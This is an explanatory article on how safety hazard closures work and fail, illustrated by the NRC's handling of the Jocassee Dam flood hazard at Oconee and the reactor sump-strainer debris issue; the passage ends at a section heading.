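# Closed-out safety hazards: why they are reopened, and how far safety case closeouts and sign-offs can be relied on

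## What does it mean to close out a safety hazard?

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has. Organisations that build or run dangerous equipment, such as nuclear operators, armed forces and chemical companies, keep lists of the hazards they know about and work through them. A closeout, or closure, is a decision that a hazard needs no further action. It frees people to spend their time and money on something else. Sometimes a closure turns out to be unsound or doubtful, and someone has to reopen the hazard, which means returning it to active review.

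Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because they sign off a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards as acceptable before releasing it. Those approvals rest on tests of one version of the model, and both models and testing methods change within months.

### The records

A hazard log is the running record of a system's known hazards, their status and the reasons for that status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military equipment projects, treats the log as a "live" document that project teams update after a design change, an incident or a new analysis, and keep for the whole life of the system. Only an administrator can edit it. The ministry also asks for cross-references from safety measures and conclusions to the hazards, studies or assumptions that justify them.

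While a log entry deals with one hazard, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The standard quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) calls for the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Many of the argument's premises come from closed log entries, so an unsound closure can weaken a safety case even if nobody has changed the case itself.

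In a sign-off, a named person or body approves something as meeting a requirement. A regulator or reviewer records a closeout in a closeout letter. *Oconee Nuclear Station External Flood Protection Concern* (Circle, 2009) describes a closeout letter from 2000, in which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declared that a set of issues at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, including floods, was resolved.

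### One hazard, from discovery to closure

Suppose a company is about to put a small car ferry into service. The ferry's steel bow ramp hangs on hydraulic cylinders. During trials, a fitter notices that the ramp sinks when the pressure drops, and that deckhands walk under it to clear ropes. She reports this, and the hazard log administrator opens an entry.

The safety engineer then writes down the accident sequence: a hose bursts, the ramp falls, and it crushes whoever is below. He rates the outcome as fatal and the likelihood as once in twenty years of service. That risk is too high for the company, so the team picks two measures, a steel pin that holds the ramp up without hydraulics and a rule that nobody goes under the ramp until the pin is in. The shipyard is responsible for the pin, and the training manager is responsible for the rule. The engineer searches the log for related entries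 and finds one about the stern ramp, which uses the same hoses.

The yard fits the pin in March, but the entry stays open because the training manager has not yet written the rule. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends keeping a hazard open until someone has confirmed every mitigation. The crew receives the rule in June. The engineer then attaches the pin's load test and a copy of the rule to the entry, and explains why the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk meets this British test when reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. The company's safety manager signs, and the status changes to "closed". The entry is kept because, under the ministry's procedure, projects close hazards but never delete them.

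Equipment should not enter use until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. In exceptional cases, and under strict guidelines, the ministry allows that declaration while some mitigation is still outstanding, so the closure relies partly on a commitment to finish the mitigation later.

### Six grounds for closure

The ferry company closed its entry because it had added a safeguard. It could have reached the same status by five other routes.

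| Ground | What the ferry's log might record | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The yard has replaced the ramp with one that nobody can walk under | A later refit brings the old design back |
| Reduced by a safeguard | A pin holds the ramp up, and the crew use it | The pin cracks, or the crew stop using it |
| Accepted as residual risk | A deckhand may one day forget the pin; the director accepts this | Twice as many sailings double the exposure |
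| Screened out as not credible | The ramp falls only if two hoses burst at once | Both hoses come from one faulty batch |
| Ruled outside the licensing basis | The ferry's certificate has no requirement about ramps | The ramp falls anyway |
| Passed to another body | The port controls who stands there; the company has written to it | The port never acts on the letter |

Only the first two grounds require a change to the ferry or to how the crew work. Under the other four, the entry can be closed with the ramp exactly as the fitter found it. Those four can still be legitimate, because no organisation can remove every hazard and a log full of trivial open entries makes the serious ones harder to spot. But each depends on a different kind of judgment.

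Accepting a residual risk means deciding to live with the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In US defence programmes, more senior people sign for higher risks, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, while a high one goes to the service's acquisition executive, with the agreement of a user representative. The acceptance applies only to a given configuration, way of operating and environment. If the risk grows, the same hazard may need a second signature, which depends on somebody noticing the increase.

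Screening out is dropping a hazard from analysis because it seems too unlikely or too minor. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* explains how the regulator did this with generic issues, which are safety problems that may affect several plants. Between 1983 and 1999 it put about 836 of them through a process that included ranking by importance. Staff estimated how much risk a fix would remove and compared the figure with the level that always earned a HIGH ranking. An issue between 1 and 10 per cent of that level ranked at least LOW, and one below 1 per cent ranked DROP. Once an office director approved a LOW or DROP ranking, the NRC stopped pursuing the issue. The NRC admits that the uncertainty in these estimates was generally large and that staff seldom had the information to put bounds on it. It made some allowance for this by setting the HIGH and LOW levels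 far apart, leaning towards overestimating risk, and having staff periodically look for new information on LOW issues.

The licensing basis is the set of requirements and commitments that a licensed plant must meet, and inspectors judge the plant against it. A real hazard can lie outside it, in which case the operator has broken no rule. Often it is unclear whether a hazard falls within the licensing basis. The NRC's *Screening and Documentation of Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution Process* (2025) allows inspectors to drop such a question if answering it would take considerable effort and could reveal at worst a violation at severity level IV, the lowest of the agency's four levels. NRC training slides describe such an issue as "not formally resolved" and allow inspectors to revisit it if new information emerges. The NRC's inspection manual (2026) still tells staff to consider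 this option throughout an inspection. The process saves effort for larger problems, but its weakness is that inspectors must judge an issue to be minor before anyone has fully worked it out.

Transferring a hazard to another office can work well. In March 2012 the NRC's research office handed Generic Issue 204, the flooding of nuclear sites when a dam upstream fails, to the office that regulates reactors. The research office skipped the usual assessment stage because a wider review after the Fukushima accident was already going to cover floods. More than eight years later, Nieh (2020) reported in *Closure Recommendation for Generic Issue 204* that every operating plant had re-evaluated its flood hazards and that his office saw no need for further regulatory action. The receiving office did the work in this case, but a register that listed the issue only as "transferred" in 2012 would not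 have shown whether it had.

### What "closed" means in practice

Official registers often use one word for several of these outcomes. Under the NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015), a generic issue counts as closed when the agency has completed all its actions, including checks that the plants have done what it required. A *proposed* generic issue, which the agency is still screening or assessing, counts as closed whenever it leaves the programme, even if it leaves because the problem needs further study elsewhere. So "closed" may mean that inspectors have verified the fix, or that nobody yet knows how serious the problem is.

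"Resolved" has had an equally broad meaning. In the NRC's older process, it could mean that the agency had set new requirements or guidance, or that it had decided to change nothing and recorded its reasons. One danger the agency marked as resolved, in 1985, was that loose insulation might block the screens through which emergency pumps draw cooling water after a pipe break. According to the NRC's own account, the revised guidance applied only to future applications and designs. Owners of existing plants received a letter, "for information only", that recommended the guidance for certain later modifications. A reader of the entry, which records that new requirements were established, could easily think they covered the plants then running.

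The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and makes safety recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. When it closes a recommendation, it records why. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists "Closed--Acceptable Action", but also "Closed--Unacceptable Action", which the board uses when the recipient disagrees and further letters would not change the recipient's mind. Other labels cover recipients who never replied, recipients who persuaded the board that it was wrong, and companies that have gone out of business. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page counts 67 acceptable closures in 2025 and 9 unacceptable ones. When the NTSB (2019) announced eight closures together, at least one was for unacceptable action. In these cases the exchange of letters has ended, but the hazard may be unchanged.

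### Four ways in which a closure fails

A closure may be *wrong when made*, meaning that the people who signed it knew of a fact that contradicted it, or could have found one with ordinary care. For example, a warehouse might close a fire hazard on the grounds that sprinklers cover every aisle, when the drawings on file show an aisle without any.

A closeout can also fail because the *promised action does not happen*. A hospital closes the hazard of swapped gas hoses because it has ordered new connectors that fit only the right outlet. The supplier delivers to only two of the three wards, and nobody is responsible for checking that the order is completed. Regulators sometimes knowingly close an issue before all the promised actions are done. The NRC (2023) closed a bulletin about a weakness in plants' electrical supply while two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia still had approved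 actions to take after they began operating. The agency said it would inspect those actions under its ordinary oversight programme.

In other cases the *safeguard decays or someone removes it*. A quarry properly closes a hazard by fitting a guard over a conveyor belt, but two years later a mechanic takes the guard off to clear a jam and doesn't put it back. Few organisations look for this kind of failure after closing a hazard, but the US Chemical Safety Board periodically surveys whether recipients still follow its major closed recommendations, according to its *Recommendation Statuses* page.

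Finally, *new knowledge or a changed system may make the closure out of date*. For example, a bridge owner might close a wind hazard based on a good calculation. A developer could then build a tower that funnels wind onto the deck, or researchers could discover that bridges of this shape sway in winds that everyone had thought harmless.

The closeout of the swaying bridge's hazard belongs under new knowledge, even though the bridge was dangerous all along, because nobody could have known that at the time. The distinction matters because a careless closeout, unlike one overtaken by new knowledge, is a reason to distrust the reviewers' other closeouts. The two are hard to tell apart after an accident, when every warning looks easier to read than it was.

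In some failures, the safeguard has decayed and the closure was also wrong when it was made. Suppose the ferry's pin rusts through after four years. The engineer had closed the entry on the assumption that the pin would last ten years, a figure he took from tests in fresh water, but the ferry sails on the sea. If the company notices only the rust, it will fit a new pin and inspect it more often. If it also notices the mistaken figure, it will search the log for every other closure that relies on it.

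The reason a hazard was closed gives some indication of how the closure will fail. If the hazard was screened out, there is no safeguard to deteriorate, so the danger is that the risk estimate was poor or has gone out of date. When a hazard has been passed to another body, the greatest danger is that the body will not act on it.

### Reopened, or new?

When new information arrives about a closed hazard, someone has to decide whether to reopen the hazard or record a new one. A workable test is whether the information undermines a reason for closing the hazard. If the ferry's pin shears under load, the old entry should be reopened, because its closure relied on the pin. If a deckhand crushes his fingers while inserting the pin, that is a new hazard created by the safeguard.

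In harder cases, the decision depends on how the entry is worded. If a software fault lowers the ramp by itself, an entry that reads "ramp falls when a hose bursts" can stay closed and the software fault gets its own number, but an entry that reads "ramp falls on a person" has to reopen. The NRC has its review panel decide whether a subsidiary issue is part of the original or a separate issue. The NRC's examples of a change in scope include a different type of facility, a different effect on the same facility and a different source of the effect.

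The choice also affects which issues people can later count as reopened. Circle reported that in 2009 NRC staff were planning to review the closeout of an old generic issue called "Dam Integrity and Site Flooding". When the agency took up dam failures across many sites in 2012, it used a new number, Generic Issue 204. Nieh recommended closing that issue too, and wrote that any similar issue in future would go to a separate process for assessing natural hazards. Someone who searched the register for reopened issues could therefore miss that the NRC had returned to the same danger.

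## Why was the closed flood hazard at the Oconee nuclear plant reopened?

The hazard at Oconee was that the Jocassee Dam, a few miles upstream, might fail and flood the plant. NRC inspectors closed the matter in 1994, and agency staff declared the plant's flood issues resolved in 2000. The hazard was reopened because Duke, the plant's owner, appealed a minor finding about a missing cover. To decide the appeal, NRC staff had to work out how often such a dam fails, and they found that the accepted figure was more than ten times too low. The only flood study on record, from 1992, also put the water well above the plant's flood wall.

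### The plant and the dam

Oconee has three reactors in north-western South Carolina. The Keowee Dam is next to them, and the Jocassee Dam, a 385-foot barrier of rock and earth, is 11 to 14 miles upriver, depending on the document. Duke owns both dams, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses and inspects them.

If the Jocassee Dam broke, the water could also carry away the Keowee Dam and cover the site. The flood would disable the emergency cooling pumps and cut off electricity from inside and outside the plant. The operators would then have only the Standby Shutdown Facility, a separate building with its own diesel generator and pumps. If it stays dry, this building can keep all three reactors safely shut down for about three days.

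Duke did not design that building for floods from outside. According to Mitman (2021), *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station*, Duke had persuaded the NRC during the plant's original licensing that the dam could not credibly fail. Jeffrey Mitman is a nuclear engineer who worked on the case as a risk analyst at the NRC. He wrote his history of it after retiring, as an expert for two groups that oppose renewal of the plant's licences, so his judgements should be treated with more caution than his dates and quotations. But the NRC was already worried about a flood from a dam failure in 1977, according to ENR's *Duke Devising Contingency Shutdown Plan for Oconee Unit*, a trade-press article on files that the NRC later released.

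### A five-foot wall and a higher flood

In the early 1980s Duke calculated that a failure of the Jocassee Dam would leave 4.71 feet of water around the Standby Shutdown Facility. It built walls averaging 5 feet high around the entrances, which left a margin of about three and a half inches. The study's exact date is uncertain. Mitman puts it in 1983, while *Oconee Flood Protection*, a later internal NRC briefing, gives only "the 1980s". By then, NRC staff could no longer obtain the study.

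NRC staff have also disagreed about the wall's legal status. According to the briefing, Duke wrote the study into the plant's safety report, which made the study part of the licensing basis. But in a 2016 assessment that Mitman quotes, the staff wrote that the walls were not part of the design basis, the set of events that a plant's equipment must withstand.

In 1992 Duke modelled the flood again because FERC required an emergency plan for the people living below the dam. This time the water reached 12 to 16 feet, according to the briefing. Other NRC letters, as Mitman quotes them, give slightly different figures, with a maximum close to 17 feet. The estimate rose partly because Duke now assumed the flood would also destroy the Keowee Dam. Cunningham, Hiland and Gitter noted in *Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard*, a draft NRC memo on whether the plant could keep running,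 that Duke had made this assumption in no other analysis and that it greatly affected the result.

Around the same time, Duke took the dam failure out of the plant's safety report instead of raising the wall. The NRC's briefing dates the removal to 1992, while the agency's 2008 letter dates it to the mid-1990s. Inspectors who visited in autumn 1994 named the calculation Duke used to justify the removal, so the calculation existed by then. Duke had relied partly on its own estimates of how unlikely the flood was, which the briefing calls "a potentially inappropriate argument".

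In 2008 the five-foot wall was still in place and the safety report still mentioned it, but the report no longer gave the dam failure or the predicted flood depth of 4.7 feet as the reason for it. Anyone who learned of the 1992 study could previously have compared its figure with the one in the report and seen that the wall was too low. The report now gave readers no flood depth to compare with the wall's height.

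### The closure of 1994

In 1993 an NRC team inspecting Oconee's cooling-water systems noticed that the Standby Shutdown Facility could not withstand the flood from a failure of the Jocassee Dam, although Duke had told the agency it could. Duke had also said the facility's flood wall was 8 feet high, when it was 5. The NRC asked for a written response and sent a follow-up team in September 1994.

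Duke had still not finished its new analysis of the dam failure. It promised to include the analysis in a 1995 submission on external hazards, such as earthquakes, tornadoes and floods, and to consider further improvements afterwards. The NRC inspectors recorded that the agency would review the submission when it came, and closed the item. Their entry does not mention the 1992 study.

The same inspectors were stricter elsewhere in their report. They kept open a question about a coating on cooling tubes because Duke would not finish its analysis until December, and another about the loss of Lake Keowee, for which Duke had promised an analysis by June 1995. They also found that Duke had closed one of its own problem reports too early, after designing new fixings for some trench covers but before anyone had started the work. Duke agreed to reopen it. The flood item was different because another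 NRC review was already due to cover the subject, so the inspectors could treat it as handed over. The handover could work only if the new reviewers knew what the inspectors knew.

ENR reported that in 2008 the NRC's research staff said they had been unaware of both the 1992 study and the 1994 inspection report. Duke had a similar weakness. The 1994 inspectors found that when a calculation needed revising, the plant's engineers had to rely on memory to identify the other calculations it affected.

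Duke sent its submission in December 1995, keeping the promise on which the closure relied. But Duke now held that the dam was less likely to fail than it had previously believed, and that the five-foot walls were sufficient. The NRC completed its review in March 2000, the year of the closeout letter that Circle described.

### Why the failure rate was too low

Duke's case in 1995 rested on a single number, the chance that the dam would fail in a given year for reasons other than a storm or an earthquake. It closely followed a 1984 study by the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, an industry body. The figures below come from Mitman's account, and the last column is one divided by the rate.

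| Estimate | Chance of failure per year | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, 1984 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 43,000 to 71,000 years |
| Duke, 1995 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 years |
| NRC, 2007 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,600 years |
| NRC, 2010 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,600 years |

The NRC's first figure is about 14 times Duke's, and its second about 22 times.

An analyst estimates such a rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of dam-years, where a dam-year is one dam standing for one year. Jocassee is mainly a rock-filled dam, so an analyst might reasonably leave out the failures of earth dams, but must then leave out the dam-years of earth dams too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Duke left out the failures of earth dams but still counted their dam-years.

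Their memo contains data on American dams over 50 feet high that show how much this matters. Rock-filled dams failed 4 times in 19,900 dam-years, and earth dams failed 56 times in 144,810. The correct rate for rock-filled dams alone is

4 ÷ 19,900 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

If the analyst drops the 56 earth-dam failures but keeps the earth dams' years, the result is

4 ÷ (19,900 + 144,810) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

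The second rate is about eight times lower, although no dam has become safer. Counting both kinds of dam in full gives 60 ÷ 164,710, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than either rate. The data are the NRC's, not the set Duke used, so the example illustrates the mistake but does not reproduce Duke's figure.

Four failures are a small sample for estimating a failure rate. The memo's 90 per cent range for the rate for these rock-filled dams is roughly 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Even the bottom of that range is about seven times Duke's figure.

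Duke's number, like the NRC's, came from counting failures at other dams, so the quality of Jocassee cannot explain why Duke's was lower. Jocassee may be safer than the average dam because it is well built and constantly monitored, but showing that would require a separate argument based on its design and condition.

The rate matters because it feeds directly into the estimated risk of a reactor accident:

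frequency of core damage = frequency of the flood × chance that the flood leads to core damage.

In its 1998 application to renew the plant's licences, Duke put the frequency of core damage from external floods at 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Mitman divides this by Duke's dam failure rate and finds that Duke was in effect assuming a 0.45 probability of core damage if the dam failed. Using the same probability with the NRC's failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, he gets a core damage frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

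However, a flood that overtops the wall also disables the Standby Shutdown Facility, and Duke's analysis treated core damage in that case as certain unless workers improvised other cooling. Using a chance of 1 instead of 0.45 raises the frequency to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 47 times Duke's figure. This estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out emergency pumps and any improvement in the plant's flood defences. Still, it shows that the low rate and the low wall made each other's effects worse.

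### Where the low figure went

Duke reused its failure rate in the 1998 renewal application. US environmental rules required it to weigh the costs and benefits of changes that might reduce the harm from a severe accident. Duke considered raising the wall from 5 to 10 feet and keeping an operator in the Standby Shutdown Facility at all times, but concluded that neither was worth the money. It also rejected strengthening the dam, without evaluating the idea in detail, because it judged that the cost would far exceed the benefit. NRC staff agreed that none of the changes was worth its cost, and in May 2000 the agency extended the licences by 20 years.

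The benefit in such a comparison is roughly proportional to the frequency of the accident, so a rate twenty times higher would have made any effective measure look about twenty times more valuable. But the ten-foot wall might not have been effective, because the lowest depth in the 1992 study was 12 feet. If someone had corrected the failure rate without knowing about that study, Duke might have paid for a new wall that was also too low.

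The staff who wrote the NRC briefing were concerned that other plants below dams had also adopted the figure and used it to screen out floods altogether. They did not know how many plants had done so, or how much difference it made at each site. In March 2012 the agency warned the whole industry in a notice that the 1984 study was an insufficient basis for estimating how often a particular dam would fail.

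### The missing cover

Workers at Oconee had removed an access cover from the south wall of the Standby Shutdown Facility to run temporary cables through the opening. The cover was part of the building's flood protection. An NRC inspector found the hole during a periodic flood inspection, and in April 2006 the agency concluded that Duke had not controlled the work properly. That November it rated the finding "White", the second lowest of its four grades of significance.

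Duke appealed twice. How much a hole in a flood barrier matters depends on how often water is likely to reach it, so the dispute over the grade was partly about how likely the dam was to fail. While considering the second appeal, NRC staff recalculated the dam's failure rate and found the error. The NRC upheld the finding in its final decision, dated 20 November 2007 in its own list of documents.

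Someone had removed the cover, a safeguard, and a narrower review would have ended with a new cover and better control of maintenance work. It would not have reexamined the 1994 closure, which was unsound because Duke already had a study that contradicted it. Nobody had planned another check of the failure rate, and the staff would have had much less reason to do one if Duke had accepted the White finding.

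### Duke's reply

On 15 August 2008 the NRC sent Duke a formal demand for information. The NRC asked which flood the plant should be able to survive, why the 1992 study did or did not describe that flood, and what would happen if the Standby Shutdown Facility failed while the plant had no power.

Duke answered in September that a "sunny day" failure, meaning a failure in ordinary weather, was not credible at Jocassee because of the dam's design, careful construction and regular inspections. The company also objected to the use of its 1992 study, which modelled a worst case rather than a credible flood because it was prepared to plan the evacuation of people downstream.

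The second argument has some merit. People who plan an evacuation should assume too much water rather than too little, and a figure chosen for that purpose may not be the right height for a wall. The NRC staff seem to have accepted part of this. In *Oconee Site Flood Protection*, their slides for a November 2008 meeting with Duke, they wrote that the study was "not sufficient for licensing basis" and asked for a better one within a year. But Duke had no other study to use in the meantime. The earlier one was missing, and the only one on record showed more than 5 feet of water.

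Duke had also claimed that dam failures were not part of the plant's licensing basis. That was a weak defence, because the company itself had removed the Jocassee failure from the safety report.

The new modelling then undermined the worst-case argument. According to Mitman, Duke expected newer software to predict a lower flood, but the predicted water level was higher than in the 1992 modelling, even though Duke was no longer modelling the worst case. Duke had raised the wall somewhat in February 2009, before those results came in.

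Meanwhile, the plant kept running. The NRC's *Justification for Continued Operation of Oconee Nuclear Station* judged the dam structurally sound and unlikely to fail catastrophically within two years. The draft memo by Cunningham and colleagues gives further reasons: a drought had left the lake about 23 feet below full, Duke inspected the dam every two weeks, and the staff expected that a reactor's containment building would not fail until days after a flood. The draft also includes the statement that "the present configuration does not afford adequate protection", which is unusual for a document that recommends letting a plant operate.

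### Two dissents inside the NRC

The staff agreed that the hazard needed attention but disagreed about what to demand of Duke. Two of them filed a non-concurrence, a written refusal to endorse a document the agency is about to issue.

Melanie Galloway, deputy director of the risk assessment division, filed her objection to a letter to Duke in April 2009. She wrote that a dam failure carried more risk than any other event that could start an accident at Oconee. Duke was then making changes to protect the plant against tornadoes, fires, burst pipes and other internal failures. Together, these changes would reduce the frequency of core damage by about 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. She thought protection against a dam failure would reduce the risk by more than all of them combined.

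She objected that the letter did not specify how far Duke should vary its assumptions. NRC guidance repeatedly calls for the most severe flood that could reasonably occur. She wanted Duke to consider water flowing over the top of the dam after one storm had already soaked the ground, and to answer questions about earthquakes that an NRC specialist had raised. She also wanted an earlier deadline. Without these changes, she warned, Duke would submit an analysis the agency could not accept, and both sides would lose months on another round.

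Galloway's supervisor, Mark Cunningham, thought the letter should go out without delay and that later letters could address her other points. Joseph Giitter, who was responsible for the letter, acknowledged in the NRC file that earlier estimates of the dam's failure rate had been an order of magnitude too low. He added a reference to FERC's guidelines and a plan for regular meetings, but maintained that choosing and justifying the assumptions was Duke's responsibility. Galloway's prediction proved accurate, and in January 2010 the NRC told Duke to redo the analysis with more conservative assumptions.

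Mitman, then still at the agency, dissented a year later. The staff were about to accept Duke's revised analysis and describe its assumptions as "bounding", which would normally mean that no realistic case could be worse. Mitman (2011) objected that Duke had started every calculation with both lakes at the top of their normal operating range, although the agency had told it in 2009 to vary the levels. The top of Jocassee's range is 1,110 feet above sea level, 15 feet below the top of the dam. If both lakes were filled to the tops of their dams, there would be about 20 per cent more water to release, and the Jocassee Dam would be under greater strain than ever before.

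He also argued that the plant lacked defence in depth, the nuclear industry's principle that no single failure should defeat every layer of protection. One broken dam would disable all the installed cooling equipment. The temporary plan relied on workers using portable fire pumps and hoses after the flood cut every road to the site. In Duke's own model, the peak flow over the Keowee Dam was about four times the average flow of the Mississippi at New Orleans, and nobody had shown that the plan would work in such conditions.

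The staff replied that they had meant "bounding" to apply only to a dam failure in ordinary weather, when the lakes would not be above their normal range, and they changed the letter to make this clear. They saw no need to analyse a failure during a storm, since FERC's specialists and their own had concluded that even the largest plausible flood would not overtop the dam. Two smaller earth dikes on the same lake would probably fail first and lower the water. The staff also did not consider an earthquake a credible cause, because rock-filled dams resist shaking well and the latest national map showed a lower earthquake hazard at the site than earlier maps had.

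This was a substantial answer, but it did not dispute that a failure at a higher lake level would be worse. It relied on such a failure being too unlikely to consider. Mitman had pointed out that nobody at Duke or the NRC had estimated how often large storms hit the Jocassee basin, so that judgement rested on expert opinion about the dam and its spillways, not on a calculated frequency. The missing estimate was a concern because reviewers had already dismissed the hazard once on the basis of a poor frequency estimate. Mitman refused to withdraw his objection.

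The NRC issued its safety evaluation on 28 January 2011, the day he confirmed his refusal. The agency accepted Duke's ordinary-weather scenario as the new flood to protect the site against. Duke had committed to building higher barriers, protecting an off-site power line and making other improvements.

### Closed in 2016, and disputed since

Six weeks later, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan and disabled its cooling. Oconee's case became part of the wider flood review that followed. In October 2012, after the Charlotte Observer reported the NRC's new flood estimates, Duke told the public that Oconee was safe and that the company had already reduced the risk (Claims Journal, 2012). Duke submitted a new flood analysis in 2013 and a revised one in 2015.

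In April 2016 Duke reported that it had completed its modifications, which included building or raising flood walls and moving some power lines and equipment to places less likely to flood. After an inspection, the NRC (2016) announced in June that Duke had met its 2010 commitments and that the plant was adequately protected, even if the dam failed. Cathy Haney, the agency's regional administrator, defended the eight years since the first letter as necessary to get the best analysis and to learn from Fukushima.

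Mitman rejects this outcome. In his 2021 report, he claims that Duke never completed the measures required by the 2011 safety evaluation, and that the NRC neither enforced nor withdrew the evaluation. He considers an NRC assessment from April 2016 weaker because the staff asked only whether a cause of flooding was "reasonable", not whether the plant had adequate protection. But he does not discuss the inspection that led to the closure two months later.

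Both accounts may be accurate. When the NRC closed the commitments, it accepted Duke's 2015 analysis as satisfying them. Duke could therefore have finished everything the agency had agreed to in 2016 without protecting the site against the flood described in 2011. The NRC's statement that inspectors checked each modification is good evidence that Duke did the work, but weaker evidence of how high a flood the work can withstand, which is Mitman's point. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because the NRC has removed key flood heights from the public versions of its documents for security reasons.

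The argument continued when Duke applied in 2021 to run the reactors until 2053 and 2054. Mitman's clients, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, could not ask for a ruling on the 2011 measures because, as he explains, the safety review for a licence renewal covers ageing equipment, not flood protection. The groups argued instead that Duke's environmental analysis still relied on the old failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

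In January 2025 the NRC's licensing board ended the proceeding, "concluding that no contested matters remained", according to the agency, as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves subsequent license renewal for Oconee*. In their *Notice of Appeal of LBP-25-01* (2025), Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club appealed to the commissioners who head the NRC. The agency approved the renewal on 31 March 2025, according to its *Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3*, while the appeal was still pending. Its rules permit this, and the commissioners can order further action on a licence afterwards, World Nuclear News reported in *Oconee cleared to operate for up to 80 years*.

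In June 2026, the NRC's secretary asked the commissioners to vote on an order responding to the appeal. By then Duke had held the renewed licences for more than a year. The following month, the two groups lost a separate case in a federal appeals court. According to POWER's *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*, the judges upheld the NRC's general finding that severe accidents during extended operation have a "small" environmental impact. That case concerned the analysis the NRC applies to all plants, and the court did not rule on whether Oconee's walls are high enough.

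## How can new evidence undo a closure?

Duke already had the study that contradicted the inspectors when they closed the flood question at Oconee, but much of the evidence against the NRC's decision on clogged strainers appeared only after the closure. Strainers keep debris out of a reactor's emergency cooling pumps, but enough debris can block them. The NRC closed this issue in 1985, after six years of research. Over the next twenty years, an accident in Sweden, clogged strainers at American plants and a series of laboratory tests each undermined part of that decision. The agency took the problem up again in 1996 and closed it in 2019.

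### How debris starves a pump

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a cooling-water pipe breaks, emergency pumps have to keep the core covered with water. In a pressurised-water reactor, where high pressure stops the water from boiling, the pumps draw first on a storage tank and later on the sump, a low point in the containment building where the spilled water collects. In a boiling-water reactor, which makes its steam inside the reactor vessel, the pumps draw on a large pool. Both types have strainers in front of the pumps.

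According to the NRC's *Knowledge Base Report on Emergency Core Cooling Sump Performance*, the jet from the broken pipe tears off nearby insulation and picks up paint chips, dirt and concrete dust. Water carries some of this debris to the strainers, where it builds up into a mat. The pumps must then pull water through the mat, which lowers the pressure at their inlets. If the pressure falls too far, the water boils inside the pumps (cavitation) and too little reaches the core.

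Engineers express the margin against this in feet of water:

suction head available = height of water above the pump + pressure on the water's surface − vapour pressure of the water − losses in the pipe and strainer.

Hot water has a higher vapour pressure, which leaves less head available. The pumps need about 20 feet of head, according to the NRC's *Containment Emergency Sump Performance*, the technical report behind the 1985 decision. If a plant has 22 feet available with a clean strainer, a mat that reduces the head by 3 feet leaves the pump about 1 foot short. Some plants had a margin of less than 1 or 2 feet.

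### What the NRC resolved in 1985

Under a 1974 guide, plant designers assumed debris would cover half of the strainer and calculated the flow through the other half. NRC staff came to doubt this assumption, and in January 1979 the agency declared the subject Unresolved Safety Issue A-43. The research mainly examined whether whirlpools would draw air into the pumps and whether debris would block the strainers.

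In full-scale tests the pumps generally took in less than 2 per cent air, which they could tolerate. The results on debris were worse. The NRC found that shredded insulation drifts in very slow water and can spread evenly over the whole strainer, leaving neither half clear. The amount that reaches the strainer depends on each plant's insulation, layout and pumps, so the staff concluded that no single solution would suit every plant.

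In November 1982 the staff wanted to apply new requirements to all operating reactors. Stello (1982), in *CRGR Meeting Number 26*, circulated the proposal to the committee he chaired, which reviewed new requirements. The staff expected it to cost $5,000 at a plant that needed only an analysis and up to $500,000 at one that needed a fix. They estimated that it would spare the public about 1,500 person-rem per plant over 23 years. A person-rem is a unit for adding up the radiation doses of everyone exposed, and the staff assumed one death for every 10,000 of them. The most expensive fix would therefore prevent 0.15 deaths, at a cost of

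$500,000 ÷ 0.15 = $3.3 million per death prevented.

The committee's own staff gave another argument for the proposal. Existing risk estimates assumed that the sump would work, so the proposal would ensure that plants were as safe as the NRC already believed, not safer.

By 1985 the staff had changed their recommendation. A new analysis considered whether containment buildings would survive a loss of cooling, how else heat could be removed, how much radiation would escape and what new insulation would cost. The agency's backfit rule required it to justify new demands on licensed plants, and the analysis did not support a general refit, so owners of existing plants received the revised guidance "for information only".

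In the accompanying letter, *Potential for Loss of Post-LOCA Recirculation Capability Due to Insulation Debris Blockage* (1985), the NRC told owners that the half-blocked assumption "usually will result in a non-conservative analysis", meaning that the method behind their existing strainers usually underestimated the blockage. It said that plants with strainers under 100 square feet, high pumping rates and small suction margins would benefit most from a better assessment. But it required neither a reply nor any action, and recommended the new guidance only for owners who were changing their insulation.

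Insulation can also deteriorate even when nobody changes it. In March 1988 the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania reported that aluminium foil was peeling off the insulation in one of its reactors. The reactor had up to 5,000 square feet of this material, about half of it with some damage, and one of the pump strainers measured 18.3 square feet. The owner of Millstone Unit 1 then reported that, in the worst case, debris could use up the suction margin of the plant's pumps. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-28* (1988) passed both reports on to the industry and referred readers to the findings of A-43, but again it required no action.

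### Ten hours became one

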